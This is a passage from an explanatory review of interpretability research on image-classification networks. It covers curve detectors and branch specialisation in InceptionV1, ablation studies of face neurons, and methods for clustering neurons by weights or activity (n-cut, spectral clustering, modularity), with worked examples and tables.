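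The formulas are most useful for telling a broad concept from a jumble. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons with their ten-concept formulas and judged that 88 of them (69%) combined concepts in a meaningful way. The other 40 were polysemantic. The 88 fell into three kinds:

- For 50 neurons, the words in the formula were related in meaning, such as several things found in bathrooms.
- For 28, the words seemed unrelated but the image regions looked alike. They read "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
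- For 10, the formula narrowed a concept, as in water that isn't blue.

"Vertical rails" is an interpretation of the formula that new pictures could test. If it is right, the neuron should also respond to prison bars. If the neuron responds only to cradles, buses and fire escapes, it counts as polysemantic, and the share of meaningful neurons is lower than 69%.

Mu and Andreas then tested whether networks are more accurate on inputs that activate neurons whose formulas describe them well. The ResNet was more often right on images that activated neurons with high scores (a correlation of 0.31). In a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. Its most easily described neurons responded to crude clues, such as the word "sleeping", that the training data happened to associate with one answer. A neuron with a clear label can therefore be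 detecting an unreliable clue. The positive correlation in the ResNet also doesn't show that the neurons caused its right answers.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Formulas and learned weights depend on a list of concepts. A group of researchers, then mostly at OpenAI, instead studied the neurons and weights of InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) one at a time. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) use the term "circuit" for neurons that jointly compute something and the weights between them.

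Their most thoroughly studied example is a family of ten neurons in layer 3b that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers one orientation. If you slowly rotate an image that activates one of them, that neuron's response fades and the next neuron's grows. Together the ten neurons cover almost every orientation, though none of them detects curves in general.

Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these neurons detect curves:

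1. Images synthesised to activate the neurons contain curves.
2. So do the ImageNet photographs that activate them strongly.
3. Drawn curves activate them, while straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly.
4. Rotating an image shifts the response from one neuron to the next.
5. The incoming weights make sense as a method for detecting curves.
6. The neurons they feed into respond to shapes made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
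7. Setting the weights by hand, following the same method, gives neurons that behave similarly.

The fifth argument, the new one, is based on the neurons' weights. The layer before 3b contains simpler curve detectors. A neuron in 3b has positive weights from the detectors that match its own orientation, at positions that themselves lie along a curve, so a short piece of curve running in the right direction at any of these points raises its activation. It has negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. The next neuron in the family has the same pattern of weights, rotated. This pattern would be hard to explain if the neurons were responding to clocks, say, and only happened to be active on curves.

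In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) carried out the seventh test by writing the weights of artificial neurons by hand. These neurons responded approximately as the real ones did to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. If their account of how the real neurons detect curves had left out something essential, the artificial ones should have failed on at least some of those drawings. The comparison is weaker evidence about photographs, where the real neurons may respond to things that the drawings leave out.

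### How good is the best-studied curve neuron?

The same team had measured one member of the family, neuron 379, in detail in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020). They drew curves that raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference. Angles activated it less than curves did, and the response grew as they rounded the angles off. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

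One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 ImageNet pictures into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The pictures that activated it strongly nearly always showed a curve in the right orientation. But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most curves in the dataset seem to activate it weakly or not at all.

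Gale and colleagues found this pattern in AlexNet, with high precision among the strongest activations and a low hit rate overall. Cammarata and colleagues did not report hit rates, because a small share of labelling mistakes among the many weak activations would swamp the result. They instead weighted each activation by its size, so one activation of 100 counts as much as a hundred activations of 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output.

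The remaining 45% came from pictures that the labeller had put in the other two groups. Cammarata and colleagues visualised the earlier neurons that had caused the activation, and in many cases this showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. The labeller had found such curves hard to see. But the visualisation draws what the earlier neurons respond to, and many of those neurons detect lines and small curves. It might draw curve fragments even for an image that has none, so a second person's labels would be a better check.

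The evidence that these neurons respond to curves is much stronger than for a typical labelled neuron, but there is less evidence that the network uses them. None of the seven arguments involves ablation, and the sixth relies on the neurons' outgoing weights. Those weights show where the information about curves can go, but not how much the network's answers depend on it.

### A car neuron and what becomes of it

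Olah and colleagues describe a neuron further up, in layer 4c, that detects cars. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. They found a more complex arrangement for dogs, in which one set of neurons detects heads facing left and a mirrored set detects heads facing right. Over several layers, each set has negative weights to the other, and both then feed neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either direction.

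They report fewer tests of the car neuron than of the curve family, but their reading of the weights is easy to test. If it is right, an upside-down car should activate the neuron much less than an upright one, because its wheels and windows are in the wrong places.

The next layer has no such clean car neuron. Instead, the car neuron in 4c feeds several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons. Because cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can usually determine which is present.

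If they are right, clustering neurons by similar behaviour would put the neurons that carry "car" in that layer among the dog detectors, and ablating them would damage the recognition of dogs as well as cars. Net2Vec might still find the group, since it only needs the combination of neurons to indicate a car.

### Groups that follow the architecture

In InceptionV1, some groups coincide with a division in the network's architecture. Most layers consist of four parallel branches, and neurons in one branch receive no input from the others until the branches rejoin. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that similar neurons are often in the same branch.

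In layer 3a, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white are in a branch that contains 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the chance of this would be about 2.5 in a billion. In layer 3b, all 30 neurons related to curves are in a branch that contains 96 of the 480 neurons, which would have a chance below 1 in 10²⁰. The researchers defined these types of neuron by hand and picked out the branches with the clearest pattern, so the true odds are less extreme. But even if they had in effect chosen from a million combinations of type and branch, the first result would still be unlikely.

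A more serious alternative is that grid size explains the specialisation. The two branches in question use grids of 5 × 5 weights, while the others use smaller ones, and perhaps curves need a larger grid. Voss and colleagues reply that 3a and 3b are neighbouring layers with fairly similar neurons, and both have a 5 × 5 branch. Grid size alone can't explain why that branch specialises in colour in one layer and in curves in the next.

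The researchers ran further checks on AlexNet, whose first layers have two branches because its designers split them between two processors. One branch learned mostly black-and-white edge patterns and the other mostly colours. The same division appeared when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained such networks on Places. In AlexNet's later layers, the pattern was too faint to rule out chance.

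Then they looked at networks whose first two layers have no branches. They took the absolute values of the weights between the two layers and used singular value decomposition, a technique for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, meaning that the two kinds tend to connect to different neurons in the next layer. The second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. This suggested that a first layer with four branches would divide by detail as well as by colour, and it did when they trained such a network.

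So the grouping seems to exist in the weights even where the architecture doesn't impose it. This finding concerns very early layers and simple features, though, and two later studies limit how far it extends. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that dividing small artificial networks into modules does not generally make the modules specialise. The modules specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and did so more readily when the network had few resources.

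The other study, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), looked for curve features in mixtures of neurons. At first it looked within one branch, on the assumption that a feature would stay in the branch that suited it best. A note added after publication reports that features spread across branches much more than expected. Even if all 30 curve neurons are in one branch, neurons in other branches that nobody would call curve detectors may also carry some information about curves.

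### Removing the neurons for faces

Neither the hand-studied circuits nor the branches show that removing a group of neurons would destroy one ability and leave another intact. Neuroscientists have long had such evidence for faces, because damage to one part of the brain can impair face recognition much more than object recognition. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues (2022) looked for a similar division in a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. Ablating the neurons that mattered most for either task largely spared the other.

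This result is called a double dissociation. A single dissociation would be much weaker evidence. Suppose ablating some neurons lowers accuracy on faces by 40 points and on objects by 5. Faces may look more alike than objects do, so perhaps any damage to the network would lower accuracy more on faces. That explanation fails if ablating a different set of neurons lowers accuracy more on objects than on faces.

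Even a double dissociation doesn't require two separate systems. Suppose 100 neurons all contribute to recognising both faces and objects. Each neuron's contribution to faces is a random number between 0 and 2, and its contribution to objects is another, drawn independently. The 20 most important neurons for faces contribute 1.8 each on average, so removing them reduces the total for faces by 36%. Their contributions to objects average 1, so the total for objects falls by only 20%. Removing the 20 most important neurons for objects has the reverse effect. The two abilities therefore dissociate in both directions, even though the neurons differ only by chance.

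If the two tasks have separate neurons, removing the neurons for faces should harm object recognition less than removing a random group of the same size. In the imagined network, both removals harm object recognition equally. Comparing the harm with that from random removal therefore gives better evidence for separate neurons than comparing the damage to the two tasks.

According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the division appeared only in the network's final stages, which contained the parts dedicated to faces. The early stages served both tasks. This fits the InceptionV1 circuits, in which edge and curve detectors feed detectors of many different objects. Nothing in the architecture or the training favoured a division, so the network must have developed it because it helped with the two tasks or at least did no harm.

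World Wide's *A computational explanation for domain specificity in the human brain*, the abstract of a talk about this work, reports less segregation in networks that learned other pairs of tasks, objects with food or objects with cars. The brain doesn't seem to have special regions for food or cars either, and the researchers take this match as a sign that brains and networks divide their work for similar reasons. How cleanly a network separates two tasks therefore depends on the tasks, and faces may be an unusually favourable case for finding groups of neurons that carry concepts.

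The groups in this experiment also correspond to whole tasks that the researchers trained the network to do. A network that learns to tell people apart could have a group of neurons dedicated to that task without having one for the concept "face". "Bed" in a Places network is a harder case, because the researchers didn't train that network to recognize beds.

### Other tests of category groups

Bau and colleagues also tested groups of neurons by removing the rest of the layer. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a conference abstract, describes a similar test on connections. For each category, the researchers kept only the connections that mattered for that category's output and measured how well the pruned network could replace the full one. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score.

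With 13% of the connections left, the median score was 188% of the full network's. The researchers suspect that the pathways for different categories interfere with one another, and that pruning removes this interference. If so, a pruned network can do some things that the full network can't, and success after pruning exaggerates how well the group works inside the full network. The overlap between the connections for two categories ranged from under 1% to over 99%. Some pairs of categories had almost entirely separate pathways and others shared almost all of theirs, so neither "modular" nor "distributed" describes the whole network.

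Finding neurons that respond to a category is much easier than showing that they form a specialised group. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, took five networks trained on objects and retrained only the last layer to tell faces from objects. They recorded the activity entering that layer and counted a neuron as a face unit if its activity correlated with correct answers on faces. Between 10% and 20% of the neurons counted as face units, and 20% to 30% as object units.

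The cut-off for a correlation was a significance level of 0.05, which about 5% of neurons would pass by chance. Most of the face units are therefore probably real, but perhaps a quarter to a half of them passed by chance. All the earlier layers had learned from objects alone, so these neurons can't have formed to recognise faces, and the last layer used features that were already there.

Some selectivity doesn't need training. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects* describes earlier studies that found neurons selective for faces or for the number of items in a picture in networks with random weights. To show that training gave a network its group of face neurons, researchers therefore need to compare the network with an untrained copy. Ablation is a partial safeguard, because a neuron that is selective by accident may not matter for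 the task.

### Concepts chosen in advance, and cases chosen by hand

In most of these studies, the researchers chose a concept or task and then looked for its neurons. Net2Vec found small groups of neurons for many of the concepts in Broden, and Dobs and colleagues found largely separate groups for two tasks. Neither result shows that the network uses these same divisions. Net2Vec would return a set of weights for any labelled concept, even one that doesn't match the network's own categories, and it could never return "vertical rails", because Broden has no such label.

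The work on InceptionV1 didn't depend on a list, but the researchers still chose what to study. They picked curves because artificial curves are easy to draw and because curve detectors are only a modest step from the widely accepted edge detectors. They expected to study curve detectors for a week but took months. The ten curve detectors make up about 2% of the neurons in layer 3b, and the 30 curve-related neurons make up about 6%.

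Olah and colleagues say that thousands of hours of looking at neurons convinced them that most are understandable, though they also report clear exceptions, called polysemantic neurons. Their judgement is informed, but nobody can check it the way they could check a count over a random sample. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lets readers who worry about cherry-picking look up any neuron and its strongest connections. Readers can therefore challenge the examples, but this doesn't show how typical they are.

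To avoid both kinds of choice, a researcher would have to fix the groups before looking for any concept in them and then examine every group. Voss and colleagues came close to the first step for a single pair of layers. They used only the weights to compute their decomposition, and saw the difference between colour and black and white when they looked at the result.

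## How are neurons sorted into clusters without concept labels?

Clustering algorithms can group neurons across a whole network, not just in one pair of layers. They start from a table of links between neurons. Researchers choose what counts as a link, how to score a division of the neurons, and how many groups to form, and these choices affect which neurons end up together.

### Turning a network into a graph

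A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, and each edge can have a number that gives its strength. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turn each neuron into a node and take the edges from the network's weights, so they need no images to build the graph.

In a fully connected network, where every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the previous layer, the strength of the edge between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight between them. In a convolutional network, a grid of weights connects one channel to another, and the edge's strength is the sum of the absolute values of those weights (their L1 norm). If batch normalization rescales a channel, the researchers rescale its weights by the same factor. Otherwise, a channel with large weights would look influential even if the network then divided its output by ten.

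Neurons in the same layer have no edges between them in this graph, but they can still be in the same cluster. For example, a wheel neuron and a window neuron may be clustered together because both have strong edges to a car neuron in the next layer.

Taking absolute values of the weights discards the difference between exciting and suppressing another neuron. In InceptionV1, the neurons for dog heads facing left have negative weights to those for heads facing right. In the graph, those weights make the two sets more likely to be put in the same cluster.

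The edges also depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Making a neuron's incoming weights larger and its outgoing weights smaller can change the graph, as well as the neuron's weight norm, without changing the network's outputs. Filan and colleagues normalize the weights to remove this effect when they train networks to be clusterable, but not in their basic definition of the graph.

Hod and colleagues also build graphs from activity. For each pair of neurons, they rank a set of images by how strongly each neuron responds and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The edge weight is the square of this correlation, so it is 1 if the rankings are identical or exactly reversed. They use activations from before ReLU, because ReLU sets all negative values to zero. Before ranking images for a channel, they add up the absolute values in its activation map, so a channel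 with strongly negative values counts as highly active, although its output after ReLU would be zero.

Activity can link neurons in the same layer or in distant layers. A neuron for beds and a neuron for pillows would probably share a strong edge because beds and pillows appear in the same photographs, even if neither neuron influences the other.

With both kinds of edge, Hod and colleagues cluster either the whole network at once or each layer separately, using its links to the neighbouring layers. A cluster from the whole network usually spans several layers, so they split it into subclusters, one per layer.

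### Scoring a division with n-cut

A good division keeps strong edges inside the groups and cuts only weak ones. Filan and colleagues measure this with the normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group Xᵢ. A neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges, and vol(Xᵢ), the group's volume, is the sum of its neurons' degrees. An edge inside the group therefore counts twice in the volume, once for each neuron it connects.

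Suppose layer one holds neurons a and c, and layer two holds b and d. The edge a–b has weight 3, c–b has weight 1 and c–d has weight 3. The degrees are 3 for a, 4 for b, 4 for c and 3 for d. If the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, only the edge c–b crosses between them, and each group has a volume of 7. The n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7. If the groups are the two layers, every edge crosses, and the n-cut is 7/7 + 7/7 = 2, the maximum for two groups.

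Dividing by the volume discourages very small groups. If neuron a is on its own and the other three neurons form the second group, the n-cut is 3/3 + 3/11, or about 1.27. A neuron on its own always adds 1, because all of its weight is on connections to neurons outside the group.

This protection fails when a small group of neurons has almost no links to the rest. Filan and colleagues sometimes saw n-cuts near zero for this reason in networks trained with a penalty on squared weights. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, because they thought the low value gave no information about the bulk of the network.

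Some papers define n-cut as half this sum, which would make the scores in the example 1/7 and 1. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), uses the formula above and notes that it differs from the standard definition by a factor of two.

N-cut is easier to interpret when divided by the number of groups, k. The result is the share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group, averaged over the groups. In the example, this average is 1/7 (14%) for the good division and 100% for the division by layer.

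### How spectral clustering finds the groups

Four neurons can form two groups in only seven ways. AlexNet's 1,376 convolutional neurons can do so in more than 10⁴⁰⁰ ways, so nobody can try them all. Spectral clustering replaces this search with an easier problem, in which each neuron gets a set of numbers instead of belonging to exactly one group. It has five steps:

1. Put the edges in a table A, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, or 0 if they have no edge. Put the neurons' degrees on the diagonal of another table, D.
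2. Calculate the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
3. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector gives each neuron a number.
4. Use the k numbers that each neuron has received as its coordinates, so that every neuron becomes a point in a space with k dimensions.
5. Sort the points with k-means. This algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

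Step 3 works because neurons with strong edges between them tend to have similar numbers in an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is λ, the average of each neuron's neighbours' numbers, weighted by the edges, is 1 − λ times the neuron's own number, so the two are close when λ is small.

For the four neurons in the example, the two smallest eigenvalues are 0 and 1/4:

| Neuron | Eigenvector for λ = 0 | Eigenvector for λ = 1/4 |
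| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0.75 |
| c | 1 | −0.75 |
| d | 1 | −1 |

Neuron b's neighbours are a, with weight 3, and c, with weight 1. Their weighted average is (3 × 1 − 0.75)/4, or 0.5625, which is three quarters of b's own number. The first column is the same for every neuron, so it doesn't help separate them. In the second column, a and b are close together and far from c and d, so k-means returns the good division. The largest eigenvalue is 2, and its eigenvector is 1 for a and c and −1 for b and d. This eigenvector divides the neurons by layer, which is the division with the worst score.

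Von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) illustrates the method with points drawn from four bell curves on a line. The first four eigenvectors carry all the information about the four clusters, and k-means finds them easily. Clusters in neural networks are less distinct, and the result of k-means can depend on where the centres start. Filan and colleagues found clustering less stable in large ImageNet networks, so they used 100 random starts there instead of the usual 10.

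The algorithm always returns k clusters, even if the network has no natural divisions, so a low n-cut has to be compared with a baseline.

### Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself

Filan and colleagues randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network in the same way and calculate its n-cut. A shuffled copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, including the same number of zeros, but they connect different neurons. In most experiments, they make 50 copies. If the arrangement of the weights didn't matter, a trained network would have a lower n-cut than all 50 about one time in 51.

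They varied two parts of the training, dropout and pruning. Pruning gradually sets the weakest connections to zero during training, until 90% of all connections are gone. The table gives the average share of connection weight that leaves a cluster, calculated from their n-cuts for 12 clusters. Each row covers five networks.

| Network and data | Dropout | Pruning | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, shuffled | Beat all 50 shuffles |
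| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST | No | No | 84% | 85% | 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Yes | No | 83% | 86% | 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | No | Yes | 74% | 77% | 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Yes | Yes | 70% | 77% | 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | No | No | 68% | 32% | 0 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Yes | No | 74% | 69% | 0 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | No | Yes | 68% | 30% | 0 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes | 53% | 66% | 5 |

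On MNIST, every trained network had a lower share than all of its shuffled versions. Pruning lowered the share considerably for both trained and shuffled networks, because a network with fewer connections is easier to divide. Dropout widened the gap between the two.

Pruning alone might have made the networks clusterable by removing certain connections. To test this, the researchers shuffled only the nonzero weights and left the zeros in place. These copies were easier to cluster than fully shuffled ones, but the trained networks were easier still, with lower n-cuts. Both the pattern of surviving connections and their strengths therefore contributed to clusterability.

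The results for CIFAR-10 are mixed. The VGG networks with both dropout and pruning have the largest gap in the table, 14 percentage points. But without dropout, the shuffled copies were far easier to cluster than the trained networks. This may be because these networks have a few very strong connections. Shuffling tends to scatter these connections, and two neurons joined by one of them score very well as a cluster. In the trained network, the strong connections may share neurons, which would make them harder to separate. If so, the shuffled copies are not always a good example of a network without structure.

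The earlier version of the study found a similar split with small fully connected networks trained on grayscale CIFAR-10 images. Without dropout, one of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles. Small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, did worse, and none of the 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles.

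### How separate are the clusters?

The difference between trained and shuffled networks can be small even when it is reliable. Filan and colleagues also divided pruned MNIST networks, trained without dropout, into ten clusters. All ten networks had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffles, but the average was 7.14, compared with 7.40 for the shuffled copies. Dividing these averages by ten gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves the cluster, which is about 71% in a trained network and 74% in a shuffled one.

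Randomly sorting the neurons into ten equal groups would leave about 90% of the weight on connections between groups. The algorithm lowers this share by 19 percentage points in the trained network, but it also lowers it by 16 points when the weights are shuffled. Most of the apparent structure therefore comes from the algorithm's search for the best groups, which would produce some in any such table of weights.

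These clusters are far from separate. A typical cluster has more than twice as much weight on its connections to neurons outside it as on those between its own neurons, and ablating it would also disturb the input to many other clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

A network's depth can also lower n-cut without any grouping inside the layers. Suppose the total weight between each pair of neighbouring layers is the same. A cluster of four whole layers in a row has three sets of connections inside it, each counted twice, and one set leaving at each end. Only 2/8 of its weight leaves, although it contains every neuron in those layers.

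This probably explains why the results changed when Filan and colleagues asked for only two clusters. About 17% of the weight then left a cluster, but none of 40 networks had a lower share than all of its shuffled copies. If a six-layer network had equal total weight between each pair of neighbouring layers, cutting it in the middle would give 20%, and shuffling would not change that figure. With four, seven or ten clusters, most networks did have a lower share than all their shuffled copies.

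The ImageNet networks show why the share should not be read on its own. Filan and colleagues compared six of them with 100 shuffles each, again using 12 clusters:

| Network | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

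Five networks were more divided than all 100 of their shuffled copies, and Inception-V3 was more divided than 99 of its own. Inception-V3 looks by far the most divided. Filan and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, which has parallel branches like those in InceptionV1. Its shuffled copies keep those branches and score almost the same. ResNet-50 is much deeper than ResNet-18, so its low share may come largely from clusters that follow depth. In the three networks with the lowest shares, the arrangement of the weights accounts for half a percentage point or less.

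Clusters that follow network depth are of little use for finding a group of bed neurons. Hod and colleagues partly address this by splitting clusters by layer and excluding any subcluster that contains every neuron in its layer.

### Do clusters need concepts?

A network might become clusterable because different parts of it detect different things. To test whether learning plays any role, Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on pictures of random noise with random labels. Networks trained on 60,000 pictures couldn't learn the labels, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With only 3,000 pictures, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than all their shuffles.

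Learning therefore seems to matter, not just adjusting weights. But the networks that memorised noise were about as clusterable as those trained on MNIST, with 73% of the weight leaving a cluster compared with 76% in the shuffled copies. Random noise contains no concepts such as beds, wheels or curves, so clusterability alone can't be evidence that a network has groups of neurons for concepts.

The researchers found some signs that clusters reflect a division of labour. They trained some networks on pictures of two digits side by side to give the last digit of their sum, such as 2 for 7 and 5. Different neurons could process each half of the picture before the network combined the results. They trained other networks to identify a digit from two examples of it. After pruning, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was 6 percentage points for the sums and 1 point for the matching digits,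 but with clothing pictures it was about 3 points for both tasks.

Filan and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of MNIST and pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. They expected these networks to have lower n-cuts than networks trained on either set alone, because separate groups of neurons could handle digits and lines. Instead, the n-cuts fell between those of the networks trained on each set. They doubt how far this result generalizes, because the line pictures are so artificial.

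### Grouping by response or by effect

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared neurons by their behavior instead of their weights. In their terms, two neurons have upstream similarity if they respond to the same inputs, and downstream similarity if they affect the network's output in the same way.

They measured upstream similarity by how much two neurons' activations vary together across images, and by whether the same small pixel changes affect both. They measured downstream similarity by whether small changes to the two neurons' activations shift the outputs in the same way, and by whether one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other's activity. Each of these four measures had a normalized and an unnormalized version, making eight in all.

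To find the clusters in a layer, they maximized the modularity score Q. For each cluster c, let s be the share of all similarity in the layer that lies between pairs of neurons in c. Let t be the share of all similarity that belongs to the neurons in c, whether their partner is inside or outside. Then

Q = Σ (s − t²)

where the sum is over all clusters. The t² is the share that would lie inside the cluster if each neuron spread its similarity over the others by chance, in proportion to their totals. In the graph of four neurons, with edge weights in place of similarities, {a, b} contains 3 of the 7 units of weight and has half of the total degree. The good division has a Q of 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or 0.36, and the division by layer has a Q of −0.5.

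Researchers can also use Q, unlike n-cut, to choose the number of clusters. Putting all neurons in one cluster always gives an n-cut of 0, the best possible score, so they must fix k in advance when using n-cut. The same grouping gives a Q of 0, and any division with more similarity inside its clusters than expected by chance scores higher.

Lange and colleagues applied this to 249 small networks trained on MNIST, with 64 neurons in each of two hidden layers. The upstream measures mostly produced similar clusters to one another, and so did the downstream measures. But the upstream clusters agreed little with the downstream clusters, even though both came from the same layer of the same network. Untrained networks also showed this disagreement, and training reduced it only slightly.

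Each kind of similarity relates to a different claim about a neuron, either what it responds to or how it affects the network's output. Suppose two neurons both respond to beds, but one raises the score for "bedroom" and the other raises the score for "youth hostel". Upstream clustering would group them, but downstream clustering might separate them. Bau and colleagues' neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees all helped the network recognise ski resorts, so downstream clustering might well group them even though they respond to four different concepts.

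Upstream clusters are therefore the more natural place to look for a concept such as "bed", but they don't show that the network uses their neurons together. Downstream clusters group neurons by how the network uses them, but may correspond to classes. One method may miss a cluster that the other finds. However, the evidence comes from very small networks on a simple task, and Lange and colleagues say it isn't obvious that recognising digits has a meaningful modular solution.

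A hidden neuron has weights connecting it to the layers on both sides, so clustering by weights may group two neurons because they receive input from the same neurons, because they send output to the same neurons, or both. In 2018, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino combined incoming and outgoing weights to group similar neurons within each layer, then merged the connections between groups to get a simpler picture of the network. Filan and colleagues point out that this earlier work did not check whether trained networks were more modular than untrained or shuffled ones.

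### Why dropout makes networks easier to cluster

Dropout raised Q more than anything else Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters barely changed. They concluded that dropout makes neurons within a cluster behave almost identically, perhaps so that the next layer still gets the information when one of them is switched off. They suggested this may also explain why dropout made the weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' networks.

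A cluster of near-copies is worth finding because removing one copy at a time may do little damage. But it is much less than a module in the everyday sense, whose parts do different jobs to perform one function together. Dropout also left far fewer neurons that matched a concept in Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, so clusters may be easiest to find in networks whose individual neurons are hardest to describe.

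### Checking clusters against a known answer

Nobody knows the right clusters for an image classifier. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) therefore began *Neural Sculpting* with logical functions whose parts they had designed. In one function, two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and two others only on the last two. They trained nine networks to compute this function perfectly. The separation was visible in the weights of the three networks with one hidden layer, but not in those of the six deeper networks.

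Weights can hide a real division in what the network computes. For example, positive and negative paths may cancel, so that an input has no effect on an output even though strong connections link them. A graph built from absolute weights still counts all of those connections.

Patil and colleagues prune much more heavily to reveal how the network divides into modules. They remove as many neurons as they can without losing accuracy, retraining each time, and then do the same with connections. They then group the neurons in each layer by which later neurons they can still reach, and merge groups in neighbouring layers that share most of their connections. On a task with two MNIST digits side by side and separate outputs for each, this method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials.

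A second task combined the two digits in three logical functions. The method usually found the three output modules, but it found separate modules for the two digits only in deeper networks. It also often grouped the middle layers into a single module. These findings come from heavily pruned networks, and the original networks may not have had the same divisions.

Patil and colleagues also use a version of Q, but argue that it fails when all the neurons in a layer belong together or when each belongs on its own. Their version measures distances instead of similarities, so lower scores are better. One big cluster always scores 0 and separate neurons always score 0 or less, so the score can't show which of the two is right. Lange and colleagues' version has the opposite bias and favors one big cluster over separate neurons in any graph. In the graph of four neurons, the single cluster scores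 0 and the four separate neurons score −0.26.

The case of separate neurons matters because one might expect it if each neuron in a layer detected its own concept. To identify it, Patil and colleagues add a test that counts how many later neurons two neurons can both reach. If there are 20 later neurons and each of the two reaches 10, they should share 5 by chance. If they share fewer than 5, they count as separable.

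In all of these studies, each neuron belongs to at most one cluster. Lange and colleagues' definition of Q would allow partial membership, but in their experiments they assigned each neuron entirely to one cluster. However, several concepts can share a neuron, as sheep, horses and cows share neuron 66 in Fong and Vedaldi's AlexNet. If those three concepts had separate clusters, the algorithm would have to put neuron 66 in one of them and leave the other two incomplete.

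## Do the clusters perform recognisable sub-tasks?

A clustering algorithm will divide even a shuffled network into groups, so finding groups does not show that they perform recognisable sub-tasks. Hod and colleagues asked whether trained networks are locally specialized, meaning that parts of them perform sub-tasks that people can understand. Checking this directly would require a person to study every cluster, so they measured two properties that a specialized cluster should have and that a computer can calculate. Importance is how much accuracy falls when they ablate the cluster. Coherence is how consistently the cluster's neurons are associated with the same input features.

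### Measuring importance and coherence

They tested six kinds of network. They trained five copies each of a small fully connected network and a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, and of a VGG with 13 convolutional layers for CIFAR-10. The other three were the pretrained ImageNet classifiers VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18. Spectral clustering divided the ImageNet networks into 32 clusters and the others into 16. They used four versions of the method, which based the links between neurons on either weights or activity and clustered either the whole network or one layer at a time.

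They compared each subcluster (the part of a cluster in a single layer) with 19 random groups matched for size and layer. To measure importance, they set all the weights into and out of the subcluster's neurons to zero and recorded how much overall accuracy fell. The test images were not the ones they had used to calculate the activity-based clusters. For coherence, they used three measures:

- Class range is the largest drop in accuracy on any class minus the smallest. If ablating a subcluster costs 30 points on trucks, 2 on frogs and something in between on every other class, the range is 28. A wide range suggests that the neurons work together on particular classes.
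- The visualization score comes from a synthetic image. A program adjusts the image in 100 steps to maximize the sum of the absolute activations of all the neurons in the subcluster, before ReLU. The score is the sum it reaches. If a single image can drive all the neurons at once, they probably respond to related features.
- Output entropy is the network's uncertainty when it classifies that synthetic image. Low entropy means that it strongly favours one class or a few, which suggests that the neurons are associated with the same class.

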